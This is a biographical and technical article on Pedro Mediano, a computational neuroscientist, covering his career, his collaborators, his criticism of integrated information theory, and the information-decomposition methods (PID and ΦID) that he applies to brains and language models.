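# Pedro A. M. Mediano: career and research on integrated information, emergence and AI systems

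## Education, posts and collaborators

Pedro A. M. Mediano is a computational neuroscientist and Associate Professor in Neural Computation in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. He devises mathematical measures of how the parts of a system jointly carry information, and applies them to recordings of human brains and to artificial neural networks, including large language models. His work is based on information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication. Shannon's basic measure relates a sender and a receiver, but brains and neural networks have many parts, and a group of parts can carry information that none of them carries alone.

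Mediano began his research as a doctoral student by studying integrated information, a quantity written Φ (phi) that is meant to measure how much information a whole system carries beyond its parts. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had made it central to a theory of consciousness. Mediano and colleagues then split integrated information into more specific kinds and used them to define emergence. In more recent papers, he has looked for one of those kinds, synergy, in human brains and language models.

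### Education and industry work

Mediano studied physics at the University of Valencia from 2010 to 2014 and spent his final year at Imperial. From June to November 2013 he was a software developer at Wolfram Research in Oxford. According to the CV he wrote while at Cambridge, he contributed there to the initial design of the machine learning library in the company's Mathematica software. He then had a short research assistantship at Harvard and, in the summer of 2014, a robotics placement at Carnegie Mellon University.

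In October 2014 he started a PhD at Imperial under Murray Shanahan, in the Computational Neurodynamics group. Their early joint papers applied information measures to simulated systems. A 2016 paper covered coupled oscillators, units that each keep a rhythm and influence one another's timing, and a 2017 paper covered networks of model neurons that communicate by brief spikes.

From November 2015 to May 2017, while a doctoral student, Mediano was lead machine learning scientist at Emotech, a London start-up building a personal robot called Olly. According to his CV, during that time the company hired a team of 30, filed two patents and won four innovation awards at CES, the consumer electronics trade show. He then spent May and June 2017 as a visiting researcher at the University of Sydney.

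His next job in industry, an internship at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more directly related to his research. From April to September 2018 he worked with Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick in a team named Virtual Brain Analysis. The internship led to a 2019 conference paper, *Relational forward models for multi-agent learning*, on which he shared first authorship with Andrea Tacchetti and Francis Song. A relational forward model is a neural network that represents the agents and objects in a scene and the relations between them, and learns to predict what each agent will do next. The team used the models to examine which interactions drove the agents' behaviour. They also built the models into the agents, which then learned faster. The method differs from the information measures of his thesis, but it addresses a similar question about what can be learned from the interactions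 in a group that cannot be learned from its members individually.

The thesis, Martinez Mediano's *Integrated information theory in complex neural systems*, is a critical study of Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). It carries two dates in Imperial's repository: October 2019 for its issue and July 2022 for the award of the degree. Mediano dates his PhD to 2014–2019 and took up his next post in the month of issue. (Imperial's thesis and promotion records use his fuller surname, Martinez Mediano.)

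### Cambridge and the return to Imperial

In October 2019 Mediano became a research associate in the Consciousness and Cognition group of Cambridge's Department of Psychology, which Tristan Bekinschtein leads. The university's *Consciousness and Cognition* page lists among the group's subjects the passage from wakefulness to sleep, disorders of consciousness, and altered states such as hypnosis and dreaming. Mediano, a theorist, could now work with people who record brain activity in these conditions. Daniel Bor, who became a regular co-author, was in the same laboratory. With Bor, Bekinschtein and others, Mediano wrote a 2021 paper on how the complexity of brain signals fluctuates while people are awake, and how those fluctuations relate to conscious level and cognition.

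On 12 March 2022 Mediano gave an interview talk to Imperial's Department of Computing, titled *Synergy and information in complex neural systems* (Mediano, 2022). He said his goal was to discover the principles of collective behaviour, meaning how groups of agents behave in a complex system. The agents he had in mind were neurons, either biological ones in a brain or artificial ones in a deep network. The talk's subtitle was about linking biological and artificial intelligence, and he argued that studying complex systems opens new connections between neuroscience and machine learning.

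He gave the panel examples in both directions. Measures developed for brains had helped him analyse small neural networks, and an artificial agent he built with Zafeirios Fountas, Noor Sajid and Karl Friston, using principles from information theory, learned faster. In medicine, one model used the entropy of brain signals, roughly their unpredictability, to forecast how people would fare psychologically after psychedelic therapy. Another used similar features to help classify patients with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. His examples also included an art project, Synch.Live, in which people wearing hats fitted with lights move about freely and try to synchronise the lights while a computer vision system gives them feedback.

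Mediano was applying for a job, and his slides cover most results in a single line, so they are better evidence of what he wanted to do than of how well it had worked. He proposed aligning neuroscience models more closely with machine learning models, further studying the link between synergy and learning, and developing clinical applications that would directly benefit patients, for example those with depression. The language-model research he published in 2026 with Fountas and others addresses the first two proposals.

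He got the post, a lectureship (the British equivalent of an assistant professorship), in 2022, but the month is less certain. An Oxford seminar listing, OxTalks' *Dr Pedro Mediano*, still placed him at Cambridge on 21 June. ScholarLink's *Dr. Pedro Mediano*, an automatically compiled profile, gives a start date of 1 September 2022, which is plausible, though it also says his Cambridge job lasted until the end of that month. Imperial College London (2025) announced his promotion with effect from 1 September 2025.

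Some of his recent papers list a second affiliation. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), on which Mediano is the last author, lists him under both Imperial's Department of Computing and the Division of Psychology and Language Sciences at University College London (UCL). The paper gives no job title for the UCL address, and his Imperial College London staff page, *Dr Pedro Mediano*, lists only the Imperial post, so the second address is not evidence of a change of employer.

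Mediano has working ties to UCL. He co-authored *Complex slow waves radically reorganise human brain dynamics under 5-MeO-DMT* with George Blackburne, McAlpine and colleagues. Blackburne, a doctoral student at UCL, led the joint UCL and Imperial study. The team recorded the electrical activity of 29 people's brains before and after they inhaled 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic drug that reliably abolishes the sense of time, space and self. After they inhaled it, activity across the brain became slower and more stable, and fewer independent patterns accounted for it. Imperial's psychedelic research centre also counts Mediano among its collaborators.

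Alberto Liardi is a confirmed supervisee of Mediano's. Imperial College London's page *Alberto Liardi* describes him as a doctoral student in the Machine Intelligence and Neural Dynamics (MIND) Lab who develops information measures for large systems and applies them to brain images from different states of consciousness. In his 2022 interview slides, Mediano listed nine master's and four doctoral projects based on his theories, with one doctoral place still unfilled. The students named were Liardi, Alexandra Proca, Tycho Tax, Madalina Sas and Hardik Rajpal, among others. Because the list covers projects that used the theories, some of these students may have had other supervisors.

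### Principal collaborators

Mediano's research has six recurring collaborators. Shanahan has worked with him longest, first as his doctoral supervisor and then as a colleague in the same department. Adam Barrett is a deputy director of the University of Sussex's Centre for Consciousness Science, according to the university's *People* page, and Anil Seth directs the centre, according to Humanists UK's *Professor Anil Seth*. Bor has since moved from Cambridge to Queen Mary University of London, whose page *Dr Daniel Bor* lists dementia and the brain basis of consciousness as his two main subjects. Fernando Rosas and Andrea Luppi, whom Mediano describes as friends as well as collaborators, are each affiliated with several universities.

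| Collaborator | Institution | Field | Work with Mediano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London, Department of Computing | Artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience | Supervised the PhD; papers on oscillators, spiking neurons and generative neural networks; the 2026 language-model study |
| Adam Barrett | University of Sussex | Machine learning and data science; consciousness science | Comparison and criticism of measures of integrated information; new measures to follow them |
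| Anil Seth | University of Sussex | Cognitive and computational neuroscience | Comparison of measures of integrated information; causal emergence; a 2026 paper on evolving reservoir computers, a type of recurrent neural network |
| Daniel Bor | Queen Mary University of London | Psychology: dementia, ageing and consciousness | Complexity of brain signals and its relation to conscious level; causal emergence |
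| Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex; also Imperial and Oxford | Information theory and complex systems | Most of the theory since 2018, including the decomposition of integrated information and causal emergence |
| Andrea Luppi | University of Oxford; also Cambridge and McGill | Brain imaging and consciousness | Synergy in the human brain; anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness; the 2026 language-model study |

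Rosas has been Mediano's most important collaborator on theory. Mediano's *Publications* list, which runs to 2021, has 37 papers, and Rosas is named as a co-author on 19 of them, the earliest from 2018. One of these, written with Michael Gastpar and Henrik Jensen, introduced the O-information, a single number for a group of variables that is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Luppi has applied such measures to brain scans. Many of the ideas associated with Mediano are therefore joint work, and he and Rosas are marked as equal first authors on several of the main papers.

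### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

All of this research builds on Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy. If a variable Y takes each of its values y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 because its result is certain.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

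I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains when you know X. Two unrelated coins share 0 bits. If Y is a fair coin flip and X is an accurate report of the result, they share 1 bit.

Two sources, X₁ and X₂, may both carry information about a target Y. Redundancy is information about the target that each source carries on its own, as when two newspapers print the same football score. Unique information is information that only one source carries. Synergy is information that is available only when the sources are taken together. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use depth perception as an example. Neither eye alone encodes the three-dimensional structure of a scene, but the brain recovers it by combining the two views.

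In his interview talk, Mediano used a cleaner case, the exclusive-or (XOR) gate. This logic circuit takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let each input be an independent fair coin, so that the four rows are equally likely. The output is then 1 half of the time, and its entropy is 1 bit. Someone who learns that X₁ is 0 has narrowed the table to its first two rows, but the output is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit. The same holds if X₁ is 1, and by symmetry for X₂. Either input alone therefore gives 0 bits about the output. Both together pick out a single row and settle the output completely:

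I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = 0, while I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 bit.

The entire bit of information is synergistic, so an investigator who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither was related to the output.

In the opposite case, X₁, X₂ and Y are all copies of one fair coin flip. Each source gives 1 bit about the target, and the two together still give only 1 bit, all of it redundant. If one source fails, the other still provides the full bit, whereas losing one input to the XOR gate destroys all the information about its output.

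Most systems mix these kinds of information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the inputs are fair and independent, each input alone gives about 0.31 bits about the output, and the two together give about 0.81. The individual amounts add up to 0.62, so at least 0.19 bits must be synergy. The true amount could be larger, because the sum counts any redundant information twice, and the three mutual informations don't determine how much redundancy there is.

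## Integrated information and his criticism of the theory

The inputs and output in the XOR example were separate, but in a brain, the state of the neurons at one moment affects their own state at the next. Integrated information, a measure for systems like this, compares how well the whole system's present state predicts its future with how well each part's present state predicts that part's own future.

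Tononi has been building a theory of consciousness on this idea since 2004. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a physical system is conscious if it has more integrated information than any other system that overlaps with it. The amount of integrated information determines how conscious the system is, and its structure determines what the system's experience is like. Tononi intends the theory to apply to all matter, not only to brains.

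The current version, IIT 4.0, starts from six axioms, which are properties that Tononi and his co-authors take to be true of every experience. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues summarise them in *Integrated information theory* (2026): an experience exists, exists for itself, is specific, is a unified whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. Tononi's group turns each axiom into a requirement on physical systems and derives the theory's formulas from those requirements.

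On the *Integrated information theory* page of his website, Mediano recalls that the theory "seemed perfect" when he came across it early in his PhD, because it combined consciousness, complexity and information. He came to think that the theory has limitations and that mainstream work on it does not meaningfully address them.

### The whole-minus-sum measure

Several different quantities go by the name Φ. The simplest is whole-minus-sum Φ, which Barrett and Seth adapted from a 2008 measure by David Balduzzi and Tononi so that it would work on recorded data. Split a system X into parts M¹, M² and so on, and choose a time gap τ. Then

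φ = I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊τ) − Σₖ I(Mᵏₜ; Mᵏₜ₊τ).

The first term is the information the whole system's present state carries about its future. The sum adds up the information each part's present state carries about its own future. A large system can be split in many ways, and Φ is the value of φ at the weakest split, after a correction for parts of unequal size. A system whose two halves never interact therefore scores no higher than zero, however complicated each half is.

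Three systems of two elements show how the formula behaves. In each, fair coin flips set the starting bits.

| What the two elements do | Whole | Sum of parts | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own bit | 2 bits | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| They swap bits at every step | 2 bits | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Both always hold the same random bit | 1 bit | 1 + 1 | −1 |

When the elements swap bits, neither element's present state predicts its own future, but the two states together predict the pair's future completely. In the last row, the two elements are always identical, so the pair holds only 1 bit and can carry only 1 bit about its future. Each element also predicts its own future perfectly, so the formula subtracts that bit twice and gives an awkward negative value: 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

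A negative Φ is hard to interpret as an amount of integration. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, suggested reading Φ as a balance between synergy and redundancy. On that reading, a positive value shows that the whole predicts the future better than its parts, but the parts may still interact when Φ is zero or negative.

### The doctoral thesis

Martinez Mediano argued in his thesis that IIT is useful for studying complex systems even without its claims about consciousness. In the first part he applied it to three kinds of model from computational neuroscience: coupled oscillators, spiking neurons and cellular automata (rows of cells that change state according to a fixed rule). He also developed new ways of estimating Φ to make it usable on more systems.

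In the second part he set out two limits of IIT. The axioms are not specific enough to determine a single measure of integrated information. The range of possible measures is large. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified them by three design choices, which together allow 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties reduced these to a handful.

The other limit is that the available measures do not behave as the theory predicts when applied to recordings of brain activity. Mediano (2019) attributed such failures partly to the concepts of integration and differentiation in *Moving beyond integration and differentiation in measures of neural dynamics*, a talk he gave at Oxford in September 2019. Researchers often say that a conscious brain balances the two, meaning that its parts work together but remain distinct. He argued that neither term is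 specific enough to determine which measure is right.

In the third part, he proposed repairing IIT by combining it with partial information decomposition (PID), a method for separating redundant, unique and synergistic information. He then ended with two studies of brain recordings that used the entropic brain hypothesis instead of IIT. The hypothesis relates conscious states to the unpredictability of brain activity, and he concluded that this much simpler theory could yield valuable insight without IIT's mathematical difficulties.

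### Six measures on the same networks

The 2018 paper with Seth and Barrett shows how much the measures differ. The team calculated six of them for the same simulated networks, most with eight nodes. At each step, a node's new value was a weighted sum of the nodes' current values plus random noise. They varied the strength and layout of the connections, and how similar the noise was from node to node. They cut every network into equal halves so that any differences would come from the measures and not from the search for the weakest split.

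They wanted a measure that rises as the connections get stronger, because the nodes are then more integrated, and falls as the noise becomes more similar, because the nodes are then less distinct.

| Measure | What it quantifies | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Information lost by splitting the system | Erratic; negative when nodes are strongly correlated |
| Stochastic interaction, Φ̃ | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Mostly follows the similarity of the noise |
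| Integrated synergy, ψ | Synergistic information about the system's future | Broadly as wanted |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Accuracy lost in decoding the past | Broadly as wanted |
| Geometric Φ_G | Distance from the closest system without links between its parts | Mostly follows connection strength |
| Causal density | Average directed flow between pairs of nodes | Broadly as wanted |

Even with only two nodes, the measures gave different results. As the noise in the two nodes went from independent to nearly identical, whole-minus-sum Φ fell below zero, Φ̃ grew towards infinity and Φ_G did not change.

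The measures agreed more closely when Mediano and colleagues used them to rank six eight-node networks. The fully connected network came last on all six measures. A one-way ring came first on four, ahead of networks that earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ, although the ring comes last on a standard index of network complexity. The order also depended on overall connection strength. With weaker connections, the optimised networks had the highest whole-minus-sum Φ.

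The team recommended developing ψ, Φ* and causal density further. They noted that their networks were linear with Gaussian noise, while real data, such as neuronal spiking, often are not. But if the measures disagree this much on simple networks, a rise or fall in "Φ" in a brain recording means little without knowing which version of Φ was used.

### A measure of complexity

In *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (*Chaos*, 2022), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues returned to the thesis's oscillators and cellular automata. They called for a "pragmatic" IIT that keeps the measures and drops the philosophy. They wanted one quantity that would work for studying both the motion of complex systems and computation, because scientists in the two fields use different tools. They used a revised measure, Φᴿ, which adds redundancy back to whole-minus-sum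 Φ. For two identical bits, this changes the value from −1 to 0.

They simulated eight communities of 32 oscillators 1,500 times, varying a delay-like setting called the phase lag. At some settings all the communities synchronised, at others none did, and in a narrow band between, communities kept moving in and out of synchrony. Φᴿ was zero without synchrony, peaked sharply inside this band and shrank again as the oscillators locked together. Randomly flipping 5% of the recorded bits could remove 70% of it. Noise of this kind is therefore unlikely to produce a high Φᴿ, but it could easily hide one in a brain recording.

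The team compared Φᴿ across Stephen Wolfram's four classes of cellular automata. Automata in classes I and II settle down or repeat, those in class III look chaotic, and those in class IV produce structured patterns that persist and interact. Some class IV automata can carry out any computation. Φᴿ was much higher in classes III and IV than in I and II, but differed little between III and IV. Mediano and colleagues tentatively suggested that integrating information is necessary for universal computation but not sufficient.

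A closer look at two automata strengthened the link with computation. Local values of unrevised Φ were high in static patterns, which store information, in moving patterns, which transfer it, and in the collisions between them. The team accepted that other quantities also peak when each of these systems is most complex. Their case for integrated information is that the same measure works on both, and it does not depend on any view about consciousness.

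### Whether Φ is well defined

Tononi's theory needs much more than a useful measure. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, examined the Φ of IIT 3.0, then the current version. Whole-minus-sum Φ uses the states that a system actually visits. The Φ of IIT 3.0 uses all the states it could have been in, and treats them as equally likely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

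1. Under IIT, consciousness is a fundamental property of physical systems, like mass or charge, and Φ is its quantity.
2. A fundamental quantity must have one definite value for any physical system, whoever observes it, and the axioms must not allow rival formulas.
3. Calculating Φ requires a distance between states and another between probability distributions. For on/off units, you can count how many units differ. For other systems there are several reasonable distances, and nothing in IIT singles one out.
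4. Calculating Φ also requires every possible past state to be equally likely. No such distribution exists for a variable without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.
5. The formula works only if the next state depends on the present state alone. In brains, earlier states matter too, from the currents in single membrane channels up to recordings from the scalp.
6. Φ is therefore not well defined for physical systems in general.

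IIT's proponents can reply that this depends on how you describe the system. You could describe a brain by its molecules, neurons or regions, over milliseconds or seconds, and these descriptions are called grains. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the correct grain is the one that maximises integrated information, so the system determines the grain and no observer has to choose it. Proponents have since worked through small examples, including one in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) with two units that behave like imperfect AND gates. In that example, whether a coarser grain has more integrated information depends on how deterministic the gates are.

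Barrett and Mediano had anticipated this reply. They accepted that a system might have a maximum that nobody could compute. But a maximum over all grains requires a value at every grain, so Φ is undefined if the past matters at even one grain.

Their example is a number that goes up or down by 1 at random at each step. Suppose you record only whether it is above a certain threshold. A number just above the threshold may drop below it at the next step, while a number far above cannot. The chance of staying above therefore depends on how far above the number is, which your record leaves out. You can't average over all possible distances as if they were equally likely, because the number has no upper limit.

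This is a strong objection to a universal formula, and the example of the two AND gates does not refute it, because the problem does not arise in small discrete systems of that kind. Treating the whole past as part of the present state does not always help either, since the calculation does not converge for systems like the random walk. Barrett and Mediano thought the only solution might be to define Φ from the system's structure at a single instant, which would change the theory considerably.

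### Weak and strong IIT

If Φ has no definite value for a brain, it is unclear what the many brain experiments inspired by IIT have tested. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues addressed this problem in *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022) by separating two versions of the theory. Strong IIT is Tononi's claim that consciousness is identical to a maximum of integrated information in any physical system. Weak IIT is the idea that measures of information in brain activity can help explain particular features of consciousness. It doesn't require all the axioms and makes no claims beyond the brain.

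Barrett (2019) had already argued for a weak form of IIT in a talk, and Michel and Lau (2020) had raised the distinction between strong and weak versions as critics in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*.

The main evidence in the 2022 paper is the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response and count the distinct patterns in it. The response is varied and widespread in conscious people, but simple or local in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Doctors also use the index to assess patients with brain injuries. IIT's proponents have cited the index's success as support for their theory. Mediano and colleagues counted it as evidence for weak IIT only, because the index involves a pulse to one site, whereas strong IIT requires a calculation over every possible state, subsystem and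 grain.

There is less evidence from Φ measures themselves, and it is less consistent. Lee and colleagues found that, under anaesthesia, whole-minus-sum Φ fell in fast brain rhythms called gamma waves. Kim and colleagues found that Φ* fell in the alpha band but rose in every other band.

Leung and Tsuchiya (2023) replied in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* that weak IIT is too weak. They considered it arbitrary to keep only the axioms of information and integration. Without the others, they argued, "integration" may mean no more than correlation, and "information" becomes a message that something else has to read. They proposed an "aspirational" IIT that stays as close as possible to Tononi's framework and makes only the compromises needed to work with real data. They would call the rest of weak IIT "IIT-inspired".

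Part of this dispute is about names, since both sides agree that the magnetic-pulse index does not test IIT's formula. Their substantive disagreement is over whether a simplified Φ can test the theory. Leung and Tsuchiya think it can test some of the theory's assumptions and predictions. But if the 2019 argument is right, a brain has no definite Φ for the simplified version to approximate.

### The 2026 assessment

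The wider debate had become bitter by 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), a large group of critics argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that IIT explains consciousness in testable terms. They saw the charge of pseudoscience as a sign of crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness through computation and function.

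In April 2026 a paper by Barrett (lead author), Mediano, Seth, Bor, Rosas and others defended some parts of IIT and criticised other parts. One defence concerns grids of logic gates, which according to IIT have an enormous Φ if they are large enough, even if every gate is inactive. In his blog post *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson compared this kind of result to a theory of temperature that makes an ice cube hotter than the Sun.

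Barrett and colleagues answered that a high Φ at one moment does not amount to a rich conscious life. An inactive grid never changes, so under IIT it would have one experience when someone assembled it and none afterwards. That experience would be of empty space, without objects or a sense of time. The team proposed replacing the single Φ with several quantities, such as its average over time, how much the contents of experience vary and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid would score highly only on the average. This defence also revises the theory, because in IIT 4.0 Φ is the quantity of consciousness. The team admitted that a grid having any experience at all may still seem counterintuitive.

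They were also untroubled by IIT's panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists essentially everywhere. IIT implies that all matter belongs to some conscious system, though nearly all of these systems have minimal experience. They argued that most other explanations of consciousness also look implausible on close inspection. They credited IIT with linking grid-like networks of neurons to the experience of space, and one-way chains of neurons to the experience of the flow of time, which no other major theory has attempted.

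Mediano and his co-authors later softened their position on one point. In 2022, following the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, they had called two of IIT's requirements inconsistent. IIT requires consciousness to be intrinsic to a system, but it also says that whether a system is conscious depends on a comparison with other systems that overlap with it. In 2026 they argued that "intrinsic" need only mean independent of an observer's point of view, which removes the contradiction.

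They repeated their mathematical objections about memory and unbounded variables, this time against IIT 4.0, and pointed out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. They also objected to researchers describing measures of brain activity as approximations to Φ. They argued that these measures are only proxies, as GDP is for a country's standard of living. Newton's theory of gravity, by contrast, approximates Einstein's because both give definite answers and physicists can calculate the difference between them.

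The team also criticised IIT for using separate units and time steps in its formulas, while the most successful theories in physics use continuous fields. They suggested reformulating IIT for the brain's electromagnetic field, as Barrett had proposed in 2014. Another criticism was that IIT does not yet explain the sense of self, the capacity to suffer or awareness of one's own thinking. The team was agnostic about whether anyone can repair the formulas.

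### The "hard problem" and plants

The "hard problem" is the question of why physical processes come with any experience. Mediano writes on the *Philosophy of consciousness* page of his website that he rolls his eyes at the phrase. He has even less patience for the "meta problem", the question of why people think there is a hard problem. He calls his approach "decidedly pragmatic". He considers consciousness science young but no more difficult than other sciences, and his philosophical work tends to use mathematics to sharpen its concepts. Weak IIT reflects this attitude because it aims to explain, predict and control features of consciousness without first solving the hard problem.

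In 2021 Mediano and his co-authors took the same approach to plants. They argued that the growing tips of higher plants and the vessels that carry water and nutrients have complex structures that can integrate information. They left open whether plants are conscious, and proposed using new imaging methods and tools based on IIT to look for integration in plant behaviour.

A positive result would show that the parts of a plant work together in a complex way, as the parts of some cellular automata do, but inferring sentience from this would require a theory that holds outside the brain. Weak IIT is not proposed as such a theory, and strong IIT relies on a formula that Mediano considers ill-defined.

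## Decomposing information and defining emergence

In his thesis, Mediano proposed repairing IIT by combining it with partial information decomposition (PID). He developed the idea with Rosas, Barrett, Seth and Robin Carhart-Harris, who studies psychedelic drugs. They named it integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, in *Beyond integrated information* (2019). Luppi and Bor joined the team for an expanded version, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). Mediano, Rosas and colleagues published the method in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, with an analysis of more than a thousand datasets.

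### Partial information decomposition

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010. It splits the information that two sources carry about one target into four amounts, called atoms: redundancy, the unique information of each source, and synergy.

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Each source alone carries the redundant information and its own unique information:

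I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁
I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

You can calculate the three mutual informations on the left from data, but the four atoms on the right are unknown, so you need a separate rule for one of them to solve the equations. Most researchers use a formula for the redundancy, called a redundancy function.

Mediano usually uses Barrett's minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets the redundancy equal to the information that the less informative source provides about the target. Each input to an AND gate provides 0.31 bits about the output, and MMI counts all of this as redundant. The synergy is then 0.5 bits, compared with 0.19 bits if the redundancy were zero.

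### From four atoms to sixteen

To apply PID to a system that changes over time, you can treat the present states of its elements as the sources and the system's next state as the target. This shows which element the information comes from but not where it goes, because PID allows only one target and so treats the next state as a single block. For example, if element 1 holds a random bit, PID gives 1 bit of unique information from element 1 whether the bit stays there or moves to element 2. Running the analysis backwards, with the elements' future states as the sources, shows where the information ends up but not where it came from.

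ΦID classifies the information at both ends. Information that is redundant, unique to element 1, unique to element 2 or synergistic in the past can take any of the same four forms in the future, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Syn→Un₁, for example, is information that only the pair held before and only element 1 holds afterwards. The 16 atoms add up to the total information that the system's present carries about its future. Mediano and colleagues group them into six modes:

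| Past ↓ / Future → | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to 1 | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to 2 | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

Stored information keeps the same form. Copying duplicates one element's information in the other, and erasure removes a duplicate from one of them. Transfer moves information from one element to the other. In downward causation, information that was available only from the pair becomes available from individual elements. Upward causation is the reverse. As far as the team knew, nobody had previously reported upward causation or the storage of synergy.

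If the data come from passive observation, these modes describe only what predicts what, despite the word "causation". A claim about cause and effect requires data from interventions on the system and some further assumptions.

### Three systems with the same Φ

The team used three systems of two bits to show what a single Φ leaves out. Each system starts with two fair coin flips.

| System | What happens at the next step | Only non-zero atom | Mode |
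|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Element 2 takes element 1's old bit; element 1 gets a new coin flip | Un₁→Un₂ | Transfer |
| Downward XOR | Element 1 becomes the XOR of the two old bits; element 2 gets a new coin flip | Syn→Un₁ | Downward causation |
| Parity-preserving random | Both bits are random, but they match if the old bits matched and differ if the old bits differed | Syn→Syn | Storage |

In all three, the pair's current state carries 1 bit of information about its next state, and neither element predicts its own next state. Whole-minus-sum Φ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

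The atoms differ, however. In the copy system, which is an example of transfer despite its name, element 1's old bit is enough to predict element 2's new one. In the downward XOR, you need both old bits to predict element 1's new bit. In the parity-preserving system, knowing both old bits doesn't help you predict either new bit. If the old state is 01, the new state is equally likely to be 01 or 10, so each new bit has a 50% chance of being 1. The old bits predict only whether the new bits will match.

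This helps explain why the measures in the 2018 comparison gave different results. Integrated synergy, ψ, responds only to information that was synergistic in the past, so it is zero for the copy system. Causal density is zero for the parity-preserving system because it leaves out synergy in the future. But the atoms a measure responds to don't explain every difference, since causal density and Φ_G respond to the same atoms and still behaved differently in the simulated networks.

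### Why Φ can be negative

In ΦID, the information that element 1 carries about its own future has four atoms:

I(X¹ₜ; X¹ₜ₊τ) = Red→Red + Red→Un₁ + Un₁→Red + Un₁→Un₁

The expression for element 2 also contains Red→Red, the information that both elements hold before and after. The whole system contains this atom once, but whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts it twice. For two identical bits, Red→Red is the only non-zero atom, so their Φ is negative. The revised measure, Φᴿ, adds this redundancy back.

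Mediano and colleagues simulated activity across the human brain using a map of its anatomical connections, and varied how strongly the regions were coupled. Near the coupling strength at which the model best matched recordings from awake people, the average Φ for pairs of regions became sharply negative, while the corrected measure, Φᴿ, peaked. A researcher using the original measure would have concluded that the simulated brain was least integrated when it most resembled an awake one.

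### Storage and transfer in 1,053 datasets

Researchers often measure storage by the information an element carries about its own future. For transfer, they use transfer entropy, which is how much element 1's present helps to predict element 2's future when you already know element 2's present. ΦID splits transfer entropy into four atoms:

Syn→Red + Syn→Un₂ + Un₁→Red + Un₁→Un₂

Only the last is transfer in the strict sense. Un₁→Red is copying, and it also appears in the formula for element 1's storage. When element 1 keeps its information and element 2 gains a copy, both measures go up.

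In 2025, Mediano and colleagues tested how much this overlap matters. They used an existing library of 1,053 datasets from biological, physical, social and artificial systems, each with 5 to 40 variables. Within each dataset, they calculated the correlation between storage and transfer entropy across the variables. The average correlation was 0.17, and it fell to −0.001 when they controlled for copying. The correlation fell in 83% of the datasets, in one case from 0.50 to −0.02.

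Without the correction, elements that sent more information also seemed to tend to store more, although the average correlation was weak. Many individual datasets still had positive or negative correlations after the correction, so storage and transfer can be related for reasons other than copying.

The team also analysed the breathing and heartbeats of 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*. As in earlier studies, transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath. But the difference came mainly from synergy between the two signals, and strict transfer did not differ significantly between the directions. Copying was stronger from heart to breath, which could not be seen in the overall figures.

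### The dispute over redundancy

These numerical results depend on a choice of redundancy function. For two elements, ordinary mutual information provides nine equations for the 16 atoms. A PID redundancy function provides six more, and a value for Red→Red provides the last. The 2025 paper's count of 15 equations for 16 unknowns includes the six that require choosing a PID redundancy function.

Researchers have not agreed on which function to use, and some of the properties they want from one are mutually incompatible. One obvious weakness of MMI is that it can count information as redundant even when the sources have nothing in common. Suppose the target is a pair of independent coin flips and each source is one of the coins. Each source gives 1 bit about the pair, so MMI counts 1 bit as redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*,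 consider MMI standard for Gaussian variables. They say it may be unsuitable for other variables, but can still serve as an upper bound on their redundancy.

Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a function to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, the probabilities an analyst assumes before seeing the data. They recommend checking results under more than one function. When they replaced MMI with another function, common change in surprisal, the storage and transfer result held, and the two versions of Φᴿ correlated at 0.95 across the 1,053 datasets. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee agreement with other functions. Their explanation of negative Φ is more secure because it depends only on how the atoms add up.

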